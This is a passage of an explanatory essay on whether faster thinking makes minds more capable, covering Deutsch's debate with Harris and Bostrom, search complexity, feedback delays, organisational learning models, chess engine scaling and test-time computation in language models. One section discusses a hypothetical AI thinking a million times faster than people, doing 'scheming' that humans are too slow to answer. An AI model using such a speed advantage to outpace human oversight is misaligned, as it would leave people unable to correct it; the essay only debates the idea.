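- **The thinker and the world together.** Nothing changes. If a simulated town and everyone in it ran twice as fast, the residents would make the same decisions and have the same arguments. They could tell only by looking at a clock outside the simulation.
- **The world alone.** The thinker gets more information for each decision, as someone does whose slow colleagues start answering at once. Her decisions should improve until she has more information than she can process.
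- **The thinker alone.** She has more time to think about each observation, so her decisions should be better reasoned. Hutter suspects that there is a limit here too, because there may be only so much to work out from a limited amount of information.

In the guessing game, a player who needs twenty answers of "higher" or "lower" would still need twenty if she thought a million times as fast. In a sudoku puzzle, though, the printed numbers already determine the solution, so someone who knows the rules needs only time to work it out. Faster thinking should therefore help most when the solver already has the necessary information, and least when the solver has to get it from the outside world.

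There can also be a limit to how good a decision is. In noughts and crosses, the players can fill the nine squares in at most 9 × 8 × 7 × … × 1 = 362,880 orders. A computer that has looked through them all plays perfectly, and a faster computer can't play any better. Chess also has a perfect strategy, though nobody has enough computing power to find it this way. Hutter imagines a chess program whose skill rises steadily towards perfect play. On a suitable scale, its score could go to infinity as it approached that limit, but its play would still improve only slightly at the end.

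Legg and Hutter's proposed measure of intelligence doesn't include speed. Their environments pause until the agent acts, so an agent that takes a year over each action scores the same as one that takes a second. In practice, many programs find better answers when they have more computation, and Hutter finds it hard to draw a clear boundary between speed and intelligence for these programs.

### What a thousandfold speed-up buys

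Deutsch granted on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the brain's limited speed and memory put some problems out of reach. His example was the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns to the start. Some versions would take longer than the age of the universe to solve.

There are (*n* − 1)!/2 round trips that visit each of *n* cities once, which is about 6 × 10¹⁶ for 20 cities. A computer that checked a billion routes a second would need about two years to try them all. A computer a thousand times as fast would finish in 17 hours. But in two years it could manage only 22 cities, because 23 would take about 18 years.

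How much larger a problem a faster computer can solve in the same time depends on the method:

| Task | Steps for *n* items | 1,000 times as fast | 1,000,000 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read every item on a list | *n* | 1,000 times as many items | 1,000,000 times as many |
| Compare every pair of items | *n*² | 32 times as many | 1,000 times as many |
| Try every combination of yes-or-no choices | 2^*n* | 10 more choices | 20 more |
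| Try every route, starting from 20 cities | (*n* − 1)!/2 | 2 more cities | 4 more |

A better method can help far more than a faster machine. In 1962 Michael Held and Richard Karp published a way to solve the travelling salesman problem in roughly *n*² × 2^*n* steps, by reusing the best routes through smaller groups of cities. For 20 cities that is about 400 million steps, which the slower computer could do in under half a second. In 2006 David Applegate and colleagues used much more sophisticated methods to find the shortest route through 85,900 points. No conceivable increase in speed would have let them do that by trying every route. Ashby had reached a similar conclusion about a machine that searches at random and can't keep its partial successes.

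The table also supports the case for speed, since a thousandfold speed-up helps much more when the method is good. Someone with a good method can compare 32 times as many items, while someone who tries every combination can handle only ten more choices. Speed and good ideas make each other more useful, so it is a mistake to treat them as rivals.

The bottom two rows may also make speed look less useful than it is, because they concern finding the best possible answer by checking every option. Many problems that are hopeless to solve perfectly can be solved quickly if a nearly perfect answer will do. For example, a delivery company would be happy with a route 2% longer than the shortest, and it can usually find one quickly.

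### Possible in principle

Deutsch's main claim is that a person could have any idea an AI could have, given enough time and memory. He is arguing against people such as the astronomer Martin Rees, who suspects that some truths may be as far beyond us as quantum mechanics is beyond apes.

But this claim is about what minds could do eventually, while capability usually means what a mind can do in the time it has. A language model with 100 billion weights does about 200 billion additions and multiplications for each piece of text it produces, which is often a single word. A person doing the same arithmetic by hand, at one operation a second without sleep, would need over 6,000 years to produce the first word. In principle she could produce anything the model can, but she wouldn't live long enough to write a letter this way.

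Deutsch recognises the difference between what people can do in principle and what they have time to do. When he said that people could have any conversation, he added that he and his host would probably both be dead in a hundred years, which limits how many conversations they can have. The same limit applies to theories. If an explanation takes 300 years of concentrated thought to discover, no single person will discover it, although a series of people might. A mind ten times as fast could discover it in 30 years.

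People can understand a fast mind's discoveries more easily than they can match its rate of discovery. Hutter suggests that if people aren't far below the upper limit of intelligence, they could record a society of fast minds and play the recording in slow motion to follow events. One week of recording the minds that Harris described would take 20,000 years to watch, but people wouldn't need to watch all of it. Students learn in a few months what Newton took years to discover, because they can skip his failed attempts. So a slower mind could keep up with a faster one's best results for a while, even if it had no chance of producing them first.

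Whether the slower mind is less capable depends on the problem. If a question has no deadline and no one else is trying to answer it, a mind that answers it slowly loses little. In a race to cure an epidemic or win a war, the same delay could decide the outcome. The plain definition of general intelligence includes no time limit, so Deutsch and Bostrom can both be right.

### Adding speed to a brain

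Deutsch has another reply, which is that people could use the technology of any faster computer to speed up their own thinking.

Harris compared the fast minds to teenagers who could do 20,000 years of scheming in a week. Deutsch replied that they would first have done 5,000 years of thinking, and before that one year, when they would still be close enough to us to want to take us along. But at a million times human speed, one year of thinking takes about 32 seconds. Deutsch's next answer was better: engineers would build slower machines first, and by then people would have brain add-ons.

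Harris asked what would happen if fast AI were easier to build than the add-ons. Deutsch thought this a bit implausible but accepted it for the sake of argument. He then compared the AI's values to those our descendants might have in 20,000 years. This answers the worry that the AI would have alien values, but not the worry that people would be too slow to respond.

The brain's own speed also limits how much add-ons can help. If half the time a person spends on a thought goes on steps in her own neurons, an implant that does the rest instantly only doubles her speed. If the neurons account for 1% of the time, she can think 100 times as fast. To match the minds that Harris described, the implant would have to take over all but a millionth of the work, and the biological brain would then become superfluous, as Hutter concludes.

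Deutsch could accept this, because he thinks a person is a program and could run on other hardware. To keep up, people would then have to move that program out of the brain, which nobody knows how to do. He told Harris that better implants would come "in the long run". He may be right, but if fast AI came decades earlier, people would think more slowly than AI for those decades.

### Ideas that block other ideas

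Some followers of Popper deny that hardware speed is the main limit on minds. *The Critical Rationalist View on Artificial Intelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, claims that people don't use all the computing power their brains already have. On this view, how fast someone creates knowledge depends on what she already knows, and some ideas block others by causing bias or self-deception. An AI would have the same problem, and would become smarter mainly by learning better philosophy.

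The post contains no measurements to support this, but Deutsch has a good example from his own field. A quantum computer uses the laws of quantum physics to do calculations that would take an ordinary computer far too long. Physicists and mathematicians had both quantum theory and a theory of computation by the late 1930s, and Deutsch thinks they could have had the idea of a quantum computer then, but it took until the 1980s. Speaking to Walker, he partly blamed the belief that computation is abstract mathematics, which people can study without knowing any physics. The scientists of the 1930s had brains as fast as his, but while they believed that, they had little reason to ask whether a computer could use quantum physics.

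Deutsch's story about Richard Feynman supports the same conclusion. Deutsch told Harris that he once began describing to Feynman a quantum computer algorithm he had worked on for many months. Feynman stopped him after a few words and worked it out himself at the blackboard. Three months of full-time work is about 500 hours, so even if Feynman took an hour, he was several hundred times as fast. His neurons can't have fired hundreds of times as fast as Deutsch's. The comparison is a little unfair, since Feynman knew there was an algorithm to find and had heard how it began, and Deutsch wasn't sure how much of a clue he had given. But knowing that a question is worth asking is the sort of knowledge that, according to the LessWrong post, matters more than hardware.

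These cases show that a person can be slow for reasons unrelated to hardware. They don't support the post's stronger claim that there is "no direct connection" between hardware speed and how fast someone creates knowledge. An idea that blocks progress makes a problem take more thought, but a faster mind still gets through that thought sooner. If the physicists of the 1930s had thought a thousand times as fast, and had needed the same amount of thought to get past their mistaken belief, they would have taken 18 days instead of fifty years.

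This assumes that people will eventually discard the blocking idea, which they may not. Deutsch points out that for most of human history, tools changed so little that experts can't distinguish ones made as much as 10,000 years apart. The 20,000 years of thinking that Harris imagined could pass without visible progress in that kind of culture, but might produce more science than anyone can picture in a culture like that of the last 300 years. Speed multiplies the rate at which a mind already corrects its ideas, so if that rate is close to zero, even a millionfold increase may make little difference.

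### Open and closed societies

Deutsch gives little weight to how fast a brain computes, but a great deal to how soon a society corrects its mistakes. These views are compatible because a society can correct mistakes sooner by letting people criticise their rulers, which doesn't require anyone to think faster. He applies the same reasoning to individuals. On the Dwarkesh Podcast he warned against fitting every short-term plan to one distant goal, because someone who does so may not find out for fifty years that the goal was wrong.

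In a talk to the Oxford Transhumanists on 10 March 2011, David Deutsch argued that the "good guys" will make faster progress than their enemies. LessWrong users debated the talk in *David Deutsch on How To Think About The Future*. Times Higher Education's review of his book, *The Beginning of Infinity*, gives Athens, where criticism flourished, as his example of an open society and Sparta, which suppressed change, as his example of a closed one. He thinks several societies tried to establish traditions of criticism and that only the European Enlightenment lasted.

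Criticism works better when people know whom to blame, which is why Deutsch prefers Britain's system of government to America's. If a policy fails in Britain, voters can usually hold the government responsible, whereas in America the president, Congress and the courts can all blame one another. In the terms of the guessing game, British voters get a better error signal. This is a fair point about finding mistakes after they happen, but America's divided powers may also prevent some mistakes.

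#### Did open societies win?

The historical evidence is mixed. In *David Deutsch on How To Think About The Future*, on LessWrong, a critic of Deutsch pointed out that violent, expansionist empires have often done very well, as European colonisers did in North America and Australia. A defender replied that the colonisers' societies, though violent, were more open to new ideas than those they conquered. That may be true, but if winning counts as evidence that a society was open, no conquest could count against Deutsch's theory.

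The critic's other example was Nazi Germany, which had some very advanced weapons, but he withdrew it after hearing the evidence. Germany owed much of its scientific strength to earlier decades, when Germans won 14 of the first 31 Nobel Prizes in Chemistry. The Nazis then drove out scientists such as Albert Einstein, Max Born and Hans Bethe, and Bethe later led the theoretical work on the American atomic bomb. This example supports Deutsch's view well, because a government that punished criticism lost scientists it badly needed.

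Athens and Sparta are a weaker example, because Sparta won their long war in 404 BC even though Athens could correct its mistakes quickly. In 427 BC the Athenian assembly voted to kill all the men of Mytilene, a city that had rebelled, and sent a ship with the order. The next day the citizens changed their minds and sent a second ship, which arrived just in time. In 406 BC the assembly had six of its generals executed after a naval victory, for failing to rescue shipwrecked sailors. The Athenians soon regretted that too, but quick correction doesn't help once a mistake is irreversible.

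#### Mistakes that happen only once

The economist Tyler Cowen made a related objection, which Dwarkesh Patel put to Deutsch on his podcast. Destroying things is much cheaper than building them, so a society could correct most of its errors faster than its enemies and still lose everything to one cheap bomb. Deutsch replied that people have become safer throughout history. He said an asteroid ten kilometres across would once have wiped out humanity, but today it would only raise taxes. But he shares some of Cowen's concern. In *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, John Horgan asked what worried him most, and he named weapons of mass destruction in the hands of people with evil ideologies.

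Some simple arithmetic shows where they disagree. Suppose each new technology carries a 1% chance of ending civilisation before anyone finds a defence.

- After 100 such technologies, civilisation has a 37% chance of having survived.
- If people find defences in half the time, and this halves each risk, the chance rises to 61%. It still falls towards zero as more technologies arrive.
- If each technology starts with the original 1% risk but also makes every later one 10% less dangerous, the chance of surviving all of them, however many there are, is about 90%.

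Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from a jar in which a black ball means the end of civilisation. Deutsch thinks that every white ball people draw reduces the number of black ones. He may be right about vaccines and asteroid defence, which protect against many dangers at once. His claim is harder to believe for a discovery that makes weapons cheaper, and he told Walker that nuclear weapons now take a much smaller share of a country's wealth than in 1944.

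Faster thinking could help attackers and defenders unequally. Chan and colleagues expect attack and defence to keep pace with each other in computer security, where AI can speed up both. They are less hopeful about diseases. AI could help people design viruses and vaccines equally fast, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to one person at a time.

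## When faster correction makes things worse

When faster correction makes things worse, it is usually because the corrections are too strong, or because each is made before the last has taken effect. Noticing an error sooner rarely does any harm. People in groups can also all settle on the same mistake if they adopt one another's conclusions too quickly.

### The hand and the glass

Some people with damage to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, show no sign of it while they sit still. But when they lift a glass of water, their hand swings from side to side, and the swings widen as the glass nears the mouth, until the water spills. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared this to a machine that steers towards a moving light. If it turns too far, it gets a stronger signal to turn back, so it overshoots by more on the other side and eventually misses the light. They guessed that the cerebellum's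 main function is to control this kind of feedback.

Wiener (1948), in *Cybernetics*, describes another patient, whose spinal cord is damaged. His legs send almost no signals about their position, so he has to watch his feet as he walks, and he falls if blindfolded. He is missing part of his error signal, whereas the cerebellar patient gets the signal but responds out of proportion to it.

### How strong a correction can be

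The bather in the shower shows how a correction can be too strong. If her gain is *k*, and she waits for the water to come through the pipe before she turns the tap again, then

new error = (1 − *k*) × old error

With a gain below 1, her 8-degree error shrinks steadily. Above 1, she overshoots:

- With a gain of 1.5, the water is 4 degrees too hot, then 2 too cold, then 1 too hot.
- With a gain of 2, it alternates between 8 degrees too hot and 8 too cold.
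- With a gain of 2.5, it is 12 degrees too hot, then 18 too cold, then 27 too hot.

The error dies out if 1 − *k* is between −1 and 1, which means a gain between 0 and 2.

### Turning the tap before the water arrives

Now suppose the water takes 10 seconds to come through the pipe, but she turns the tap every 5 seconds, with a gain of 1. Her first turn sets the tap correctly. Five seconds later the water reaching her is still 8 degrees too cold, so she turns the tap by another 8 degrees, which makes it 8 too hot. At the next turn she feels the water from her first, correct setting and leaves the tap alone. Then the hot water arrives, and she turns the tap back to the right setting. Five seconds later the water is still hot, so she turns the tap down another 8 degrees, which makes it 8 too cold. The tap is now back where it started, and the cycle repeats every six turns.

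In general, if each correction uses information that is *d* steps old,

*e*(*t* + 1) = *e*(*t*) − *k* *e*(*t* − *d*)

where *e*(*t*) is the error at step *t*. At the largest safe gain, the error swings for ever without growing or shrinking. We can picture it as the height of a point that moves round a circle of radius 1, turning through the same angle θ at each step.

1. In one step the point moves along a straight line of length 2 sin(θ/2). The direction of this line is a quarter turn ahead of the point's position halfway through the step.
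2. The correction has to produce this movement. Its length is *k*, and its direction is half a turn from the point's position *d* steps earlier.
3. The two directions match only if the point makes a quarter turn between that earlier position and the middle of the current step. This takes *d* + ½ steps, so θ = 180°/(2*d* + 1).
4. The lengths must match too, so *k* = 2 sin(θ/2) = 2 sin(90°/(2*d* + 1)), or 2 sin(π/(2(2*d* + 1))) in radians.

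The swings die out if the gain is smaller and grow if it is larger. The table applies this to the 10-second pipe. The last column gives the largest gain that never causes overshoot, which is *d*^*d*/(*d* + 1)^(*d* + 1).

| Seconds between turns | Delay in steps, *d* | Gain above which the error grows | Largest gain without overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 3.3 | 2 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
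| 1.7 | 5 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.17 | 0.04 |

A shorter pipe always widens the safe range in this model, whereas a higher gain can make the error grow. But a faster bather still has the same pipe, so if she turns the tap every second, she makes nine more turns before she feels the result of the first. A gain of 0.5 works well if she waits to feel the result of each turn, but it makes the error grow if she applies it every second.

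Turning the tap gently every second is safe but slow. With the largest gain that never overshoots, she needs about half a minute to get the tap within 1 degree of the right setting. If she waits until the water temperature reflects the tap's current setting, she can use a gain of 1 and get it right in a single turn.

A fast bather could do better by remembering the turns she has already made and allowing for the water still in the pipe. Wiener calls this anticipatory feedback, and his example is a duck hunter who aims at where the duck will be. The bather would need to know how long the pipe is, so thinking faster would help only if she also had an accurate model of the shower.

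#### Finding out how hard to steer

A controller also needs information about how strongly the world responds to its actions. Wiener says that drivers on an icy road give the steering wheel a series of quick, small turns, too weak to cause a serious skid but strong enough to show how well the tyres grip. These turns do little to correct the car's course, but they help the driver judge how hard it is safe to steer.

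#### When no gain is safe

Even a machine with no fixed delay can overshoot if its parts respond sluggishly. Wiener calculated that a machine with one or two sluggish parts in a row stays stable with any amount of feedback, but one with three equal sluggish parts is stable only up to a limit. He printed this limit as 1/8, but his own equations give 8.

The heater in the water bath described earlier supplied 9 degrees of warmth for every degree of error. If its heat had to pass through three equally slow stages before reaching the thermometer, a ratio of 9 would exceed the limit, and the temperature would swing more and more widely. The designer would have to accept a larger lasting error or remove one of the stages.

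In one of Wiener's examples, a ship's automatic pilot would overshoot at any gain. It makes the rudder turn faster the further the ship is off course, so the rudder would keep turning until the ship was back on course. By then the rudder would be far over to one side and would carry the ship past. A weaker correction would only make the swings slower. The solution is to measure the rudder's angle as well and keep it in proportion to the ship's error, so that the rudder moves back to the centre as the ship returns to its course. This improves the error signal, which changing the strength or speed of the correction could not do.

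Slow correction is often good enough. Wiener points out that the loops controlling body temperature and blood chemistry are slower than those controlling movement, and rely partly on hormones and slow nerve fibres. Hardly any change in the blood does lasting damage within a small fraction of a second, so the body gains little by reacting faster.

### Chasing noise

An error signal usually contains some noise. The bather might think that the water is a degree too cold when it is exactly right, and turn the tap when she should have left it alone. If *n* is the noise in her reading, then

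new error = (1 − *k*) × old error − *k* × *n*

Over many turns the variance of her error, *V*, settles at a level where each turn removes as much as it adds. If the noise is independent from one turn to the next and has variance σ², then

*V* = (1 − *k*)²*V* + *k*²σ²

which gives *V* = σ² × *k*/(2 − *k*). Here is what that means if her readings are typically off by 1 degree and she waits for the water each time:

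| Gain | Turns to reduce an 8-degree error to 1 degree, ignoring noise | Typical lasting error from noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 0.2 degrees |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.6 degrees |
| 1 | 1 | 1 degree |
| 1.5 | 3 | 1.7 degrees |
| 1.9 | 20 | 4.4 degrees |

Raising the gain toward 1 makes her corrections faster but less accurate, and raising it above 1 makes them both slower and less accurate. As in the thermometer example, the best gain depends on how much the right setting drifts.

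Fast thinking can help here if she uses it to take more readings before she acts. The average of ten independent readings has a tenth of the variance of one reading. With a gain of 1, her typical lasting error would fall from 1 degree to about 0.3, and she could still correct an 8-degree error in one turn.

Correction can also introduce errors. In a quantum computer, a correction takes extra measurements and operations, any of which can go wrong. The standard method is to correct after every gate, or basic operation. In *How Often Must Quantum Error Correction be Implemented?*, Weinstein used simulations to argue that this is unnecessary and that designers should correct less often.

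### When slow learners help everyone

James March, who studied organisations, found a different cost of speed. In *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991), he simulated an organisation with an official set of beliefs, which he called its code. The code stands for things like manuals, rules and customs. Learning goes both ways:

1. The members gradually replace their own beliefs with those in the code.
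2. The code gradually adopts the beliefs of the members who know more than it does.

The organisation can learn from a member only while that member still disagrees with the code. If members have a 90% chance of adopting each official belief in each round, only 1% of their differing beliefs survive two rounds. If the chance is 10%, 81% survive two rounds and 35% survive ten, so the organisation has much longer to add the good ones to the code.

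March found that organisations with a mixture of fast and slow learners ended up knowing more. The slow learners contributed most of the gain, but the fast learners got most of the benefit because they quickly adopted what others had added to the organisation's code. An organisation may struggle to keep enough slow learners because learning slowly puts them at a personal disadvantage.

New members can have a similar effect. Moderate staff turnover helps when people learn the code quickly, because newcomers bring beliefs that differ from it. If people learn slowly, turnover does harm because they leave before learning much.

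The model shows that copying can be too fast when differences of opinion are the only source of improvement. Its simulated members learn only from the code and never test a belief against the world. A fast learner who ran her own experiments could keep bringing in new information, so the result doesn't mean that fast learning is bad in general.

#### Better on average but seldom first

March's paper also considers competitions in which only first place counts. Learning usually makes performance better and more consistent, but consistency lowers the chance of finishing first against many competitors.

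For example, suppose 100 rivals get scores that follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A company whose scores follow the same curve has a 1 in 101 chance of beating them all. If it learns a standard method that raises its mean to 0.5 and halves its spread, it will beat any given rival 67% of the time. But its chance of coming first falls to about 1 in 1,800, because it hardly ever gets an exceptional score.

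March concluded that organisations tend to refine their existing practices faster than they explore alternatives, which helps them in the short run but can destroy them in the long run.

### Should scientists share their results more slowly?

The philosopher Kevin Zollman asked a similar question about scientists in *The communication structure of epistemic communities* (2007), where he simulated a model that two economists had first suggested. In the model, doctors know how well an old treatment works but are unsure about a new one. Each doctor uses whichever seems better, and learns from the results and from any colleagues who share theirs. After some bad luck, everyone may give up on the new treatment, and then nobody will collect the evidence that could show it was better.

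A simplified version with five clinics shows how sharing can make this more likely. The old drug cures 50% of patients and the new one cures 55%, though nobody knows that yet. Each clinic tries the new drug on 20 patients and stops using it if fewer than half recover.

- **If the clinics pool their results,** they judge the drug on 100 patients. There is a 13% chance that fewer than half recover, and then all five clinics give up a better drug for good.
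- **If each clinic judges by its own results,** it has a 25% chance of giving up the drug. But the chance that all five do so is only about 1 in 1,000. The others go on collecting evidence, which can eventually change their colleagues' minds.

The independent clinics are also slower to reach the truth, because there is a 76% chance that at least one of them goes back to the worse drug for a while. Zollman found the same trade-off in his simulations. Communities that shared less were more reliable in some situations, but they took longer to reach the right answer.

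The benefit of sharing less depends heavily on numbers such as the new drug's cure rate. If the new drug cured 75% of patients, the chance that the pooled results would mislead the clinics would be less than one in a million. The clinics would then lose almost nothing by sharing, and patients would get the better drug sooner.

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017, *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*) found that the advantage of sharing less appears only in a narrow range of cases and disappears when the model's settings change. They argue that advising scientists to communicate less is a bad idea because only robust results should guide real scientific communities. This is a strong reply because usually nobody knows beforehand whether a question falls within that range, while the delay from sharing less is much more predictable.

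*Social network structure and the achievement of consensus* (Zollman, 2012), a later study of two other models, found that more contact between people who disagreed could help them agree and get closer to the truth, but didn't always. Zollman advises against supporting more contact without qualification, which is a weaker conclusion than recommending less contact.

Groups can also avoid the problem without hiding any results. The clinics in the example went wrong because they all stopped testing the new drug. They could share everything and agree that one clinic will keep testing it for a while. They would get the benefit of fast communication and could still discover that they had been wrong.

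### Making errors faster than you can fix them

Elliot Temple, a writer who builds on Popper's philosophy, thinks many people fail because they attempt things that are too hard for them. Temple calls this "overreach" and discusses it in essays such as *Overreach Summary* and *Life, Overreaching and Correcting Error*. CF Dictionary's *Overreach* quotes Temple's definition that people are overreaching when their "error rate exceeds" their "error correction rate".

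Speed leads to overreach when someone creates errors faster than she can fix them. A programmer who creates 5 bugs a day and can fix 6 will keep up. If she starts writing code twice as fast but can still fix only 6 bugs a day, she will create 10 a day and have a backlog of 1,000 after 250 working days. If she also doubles her fixing speed, she can fix 12 a day and will still keep up. But if she was already overreaching, doing everything twice as fast will make the backlog grow twice as fast.

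Errors also differ in importance. *Error Rate* explains that Temple gives them different weights, because a few serious ones can matter more than many trivial ones. For a programmer, a single bug that deletes customers' files may be worse than a long list of spelling mistakes.

Temple also advises people to keep about a third of their error-correcting capacity spare. This makes sense even for someone who can keep up on average, because errors don't arrive evenly. In the simplest model of a queue, errors arrive at random and take varying amounts of time to fix. The average number of unfixed errors is *u*/(1 − *u*), where *u* is the fraction of capacity in use. That average is 2 when two thirds of capacity is in use, 9 at 90%, and 99 at 99%.

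A backlog can also make someone less able to clear it. In a program with many bugs, it is harder to tell which one caused a failure. Another summary of Temple's views, also called *Overreach*, adds that people with too many unsolved problems start to find criticism unpleasant and ignore it. They then correct even fewer errors, and the backlog grows faster. The recommended solution is to take on easier work and advance only in small steps, each at most about 20% harder than something the person has clearly succeeded at.

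The arithmetic is sound, but Temple's claim about people is much less certain. CF Dictionary says most adults have been overreaching since childhood, but gives no data. The 20% limit is also hard to apply, because few tasks come with a measure of difficulty.

#### Should beginners go slowly?

Temple advises beginners to do things slowly and correctly, and speed up later. In a 2018 email quoted by Evam (2018), Temple describes a coach for the video game *Overwatch* who told players not to copy experts' speed until they understood what the experts were doing. Temple says the same about typing, and thinks people learn less effectively if they start fast and try to fix their mistakes as they go. Evam compares Temple's advice to practising a piece of music with a metronome and raising the speed gradually.

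This seems to conflict with the word-pair and museum experiments, in which mistakes helped people learn. But those learners got feedback immediately, so they could make many mistakes without building up a backlog of uncorrected ones.

A beginner who types too fast may not notice which finger went wrong until she has made several more mistakes. If a program stopped her at each wrong key and showed her the right finger, she could probably learn while typing faster. How fast she should practise therefore depends partly on how soon she gets useful feedback, not only on how many mistakes she makes.

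## What extra speed has bought in games, AI models, people and laboratories

Chess gives the clearest measurements of how much extra speed helps, because a researcher can double a program's computing time, change nothing else, and count how many more games it wins.

### Games

Chess players measure strength in Elo points. A player with *D* points more than her opponent should score

1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

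of the available points, with a draw counting as half. A lead of 100 points means a score of 64%, and a lead of 400 means 91%.

In the late 1970s Ken Thompson, who had helped build the chess machine Belle, played copies of it against each other. A copy that looked three half-moves ahead scored only 4 points out of 20 against a copy that looked four ahead. Thompson estimated that doubling the machine's speed added about 100 Elo points, although the gains shrank once its rating passed about 2,000.

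More recently, *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) described a program trained from scratch in two and a half days on eight graphics cards. Its rating was 1,658 when it chose moves from its neural network's initial output without searching, 2,456 with 100 searches per move, and 3,251 with 100,000. Each search follows one line of play and evaluates the position at the end.

*Useful data*, published by the developers of the leading chess program, Stockfish, reports similar measurements. In one match, two copies of the same version played each other, one with about a minute per game and the other with eight times as long. The copy with more time won 561 games, drew 434 and lost 5.

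| Program | Increase in thinking | Elo points gained per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Braun's program | 100 → 1,000 searches a move | 141 |
| Braun's program | 1,000 → 10,000 searches a move | 57 |
| Braun's program | 10,000 → 100,000 searches a move | 41 |
| Stockfish | 10 → 80 seconds a game | 131 |
| Stockfish | 60 → 480 seconds a game | 73 |

The gains shrink partly because strong programs usually draw, even when one is better. When Stockfish 17 played the older Stockfish 14 from balanced openings, with a minute each, 62% of the pairs of games ended level and Stockfish 17 led by only 72 points. It led by 164 points from openings that favoured one side.

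Whether the returns look small also depends on the scale used to measure them. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that equal gains in Elo multiply relative strength by equal factors, so every 73 points multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.5. But a program that already beats every human gains nothing from a higher Elo when it plays humans.

Better software can make up for a large difference in speed. The chess program Stockfish 14 needs about six times as long as Stockfish 17 to play equally well in ten-second games, and about sixteen times as long in one-minute games. So the better program also gains more from extra time, as the comparison of good and bad methods for the travelling salesman problem would suggest.

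#### Several searches at once

A program can also save time by running searches in parallel. In Braun's tests with 1,000 searches a move, running 16 at once made matches about eleven times as fast and weakened play by about 45 Elo points, which is within the margin of error. With only 100 searches a move, the loss was about 235 points.

The results of earlier searches normally guide where each new one looks. A search that starts before those results come back lacks that guidance, as the bather did when she turned the tap before the water had arrived. A long search has more time to recover from the poorly chosen steps that result. Stockfish also loses a little this way. It gained 179 points from eight processors working together, but 218 from running eight times as long on one processor.

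#### Search or training

A game-playing program can use computing power to train before a game or to search possible moves during it. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) compared the two in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. On a 9 × 9 board, a program with ten times as much training needed about a fifteenth as much search to play equally well, for example about four positions a move instead of 64.

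Jones also found that a program with twice as much training computation as its opponent won about two thirds of their games. A simple model gives the same figure. Each player draws one random number per unit of computation, and the highest number wins. If one player draws 200 numbers and the other draws 100, each of the 300 is equally likely to be the highest, so the first player wins two thirds of the time. Jones suggests that more computation may similarly give a program a larger pool of strategies, but says the match could be a coincidence.

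Search can't easily make up for a much weaker network. Braun trained a second network with about a thirteenth as many adjustable numbers, and it reached 2,873 with 100,000 searches a move, slightly less than the larger network reached with 1,000. The comparison slightly disadvantages the smaller network, because each of its searches takes less computation.

In simpler games, extra speed stops helping sooner. *AlphaViT* (2024) reports that a search program for Connect 4 improved greatly as its simulated games per move rose from 10 to 1,600, but quadrupling that to 6,400 added only about 30 points. In Hex, Jones's best programs matched perfect play on boards up to 9 × 9, where more speed could not improve their results.

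### AI models

Language models show a similar pattern in board games. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024) found that a model's chess rating rose by roughly the same amount each time the number of simulations grew by the same factor. On other tasks, a model can use more computation by reasoning for longer, revising its answer repeatedly, or making several separate attempts.

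The arithmetic of separate attempts is simple. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* each time, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Making 44 attempts gives a 99% chance of at least one success if each attempt has a 10% chance of succeeding, but only a 0.4% chance if each has a 1 in 10,000 chance.

This helps explain why scores often rise with the logarithm of computation. A model might solve 20 of a test's problems about once in 10 attempts, another 20 once in 100, another 20 once in 1,000, and so on. Each tenfold increase in attempts would then let it solve about 20 more problems, so each equal gain in score would take ten times as many attempts as the one before.

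#### Finding an answer and choosing it

When a model makes several attempts at a task, its chance of success is the chance that at least one attempt is right, multiplied by the chance that it then submits a right one. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured these two chances separately in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* They gave five low-priced reasoning models 350 tasks and compared a single attempt with three ways of using more computation. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points.

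| Task | Two attempts, chosen by a simple rule | Three attempts, judged by the same model | Review and revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +0.7 | +4.0 | +0.8 |
| Programming | +6.2 | −8.6 | −0.5 |
| Using apps | −4.2 | −4.6 | −7.2 |
| Using a command line | 0 | 0 | −5.0 |

Only two of the five models used review and revision, because the others couldn't fit a full-length critique alongside the answer. Two attempts could hardly help in mathematics, because the answer was chosen by majority vote and two different answers don't produce a majority.

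The loss in programming came mainly from selecting programs rather than writing them. GLM-5 wrote at least one correct program for 88 of 100 problems but submitted a correct one for only 55, mostly because the judging stage returned no usable choice. When Yang and colleagues reran the selection and kept the first program whenever this happened, the average loss of 8.6 points became a gain of 3.6.

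An even simpler rule worked better: run all three programs on the few public examples of inputs and correct outputs that came with each problem, and keep the one that passed the most. It picked a correct program in 453 of the 457 cases where one existed, while the models' own judgement had led to 376 correct submissions. The models had seen the same examples, so the gain came from using them properly as an external check.

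Using apps is harder because a mistake may send an email or delete a file, and a program can't discard that attempt and start again. The models therefore compared several plans and carried out only one. Two of the models often failed to produce plans in the required format, so many of their plans couldn't be used. The results are weak evidence about whether planning helps, but they do show that extra stages can add new ways to fail. Formatting failures don't explain the decline in DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, whose successes fell from 78 tasks out of 160 to 55 when it reviewed its work after every two steps.

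In mathematics, a better model outperformed a weaker one given extra thinking. DeepSeek's best result with extra thinking was 52 problems out of 60, at about 18 cents each. Claude Opus 5.5 got 57 right with a single attempt, at about 10 cents each. At DeepSeek's off-peak prices, about half as high, its method was slightly cheaper than Opus but still less accurate.

A company can plan for this trade-off when it trains a model. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) optimises the compute used for training and for repeated attempts together. If a model will make many attempts at each problem, it is better to train a smaller model on more data than would otherwise be sensible, because each attempt then takes less compute.

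#### Getting stuck

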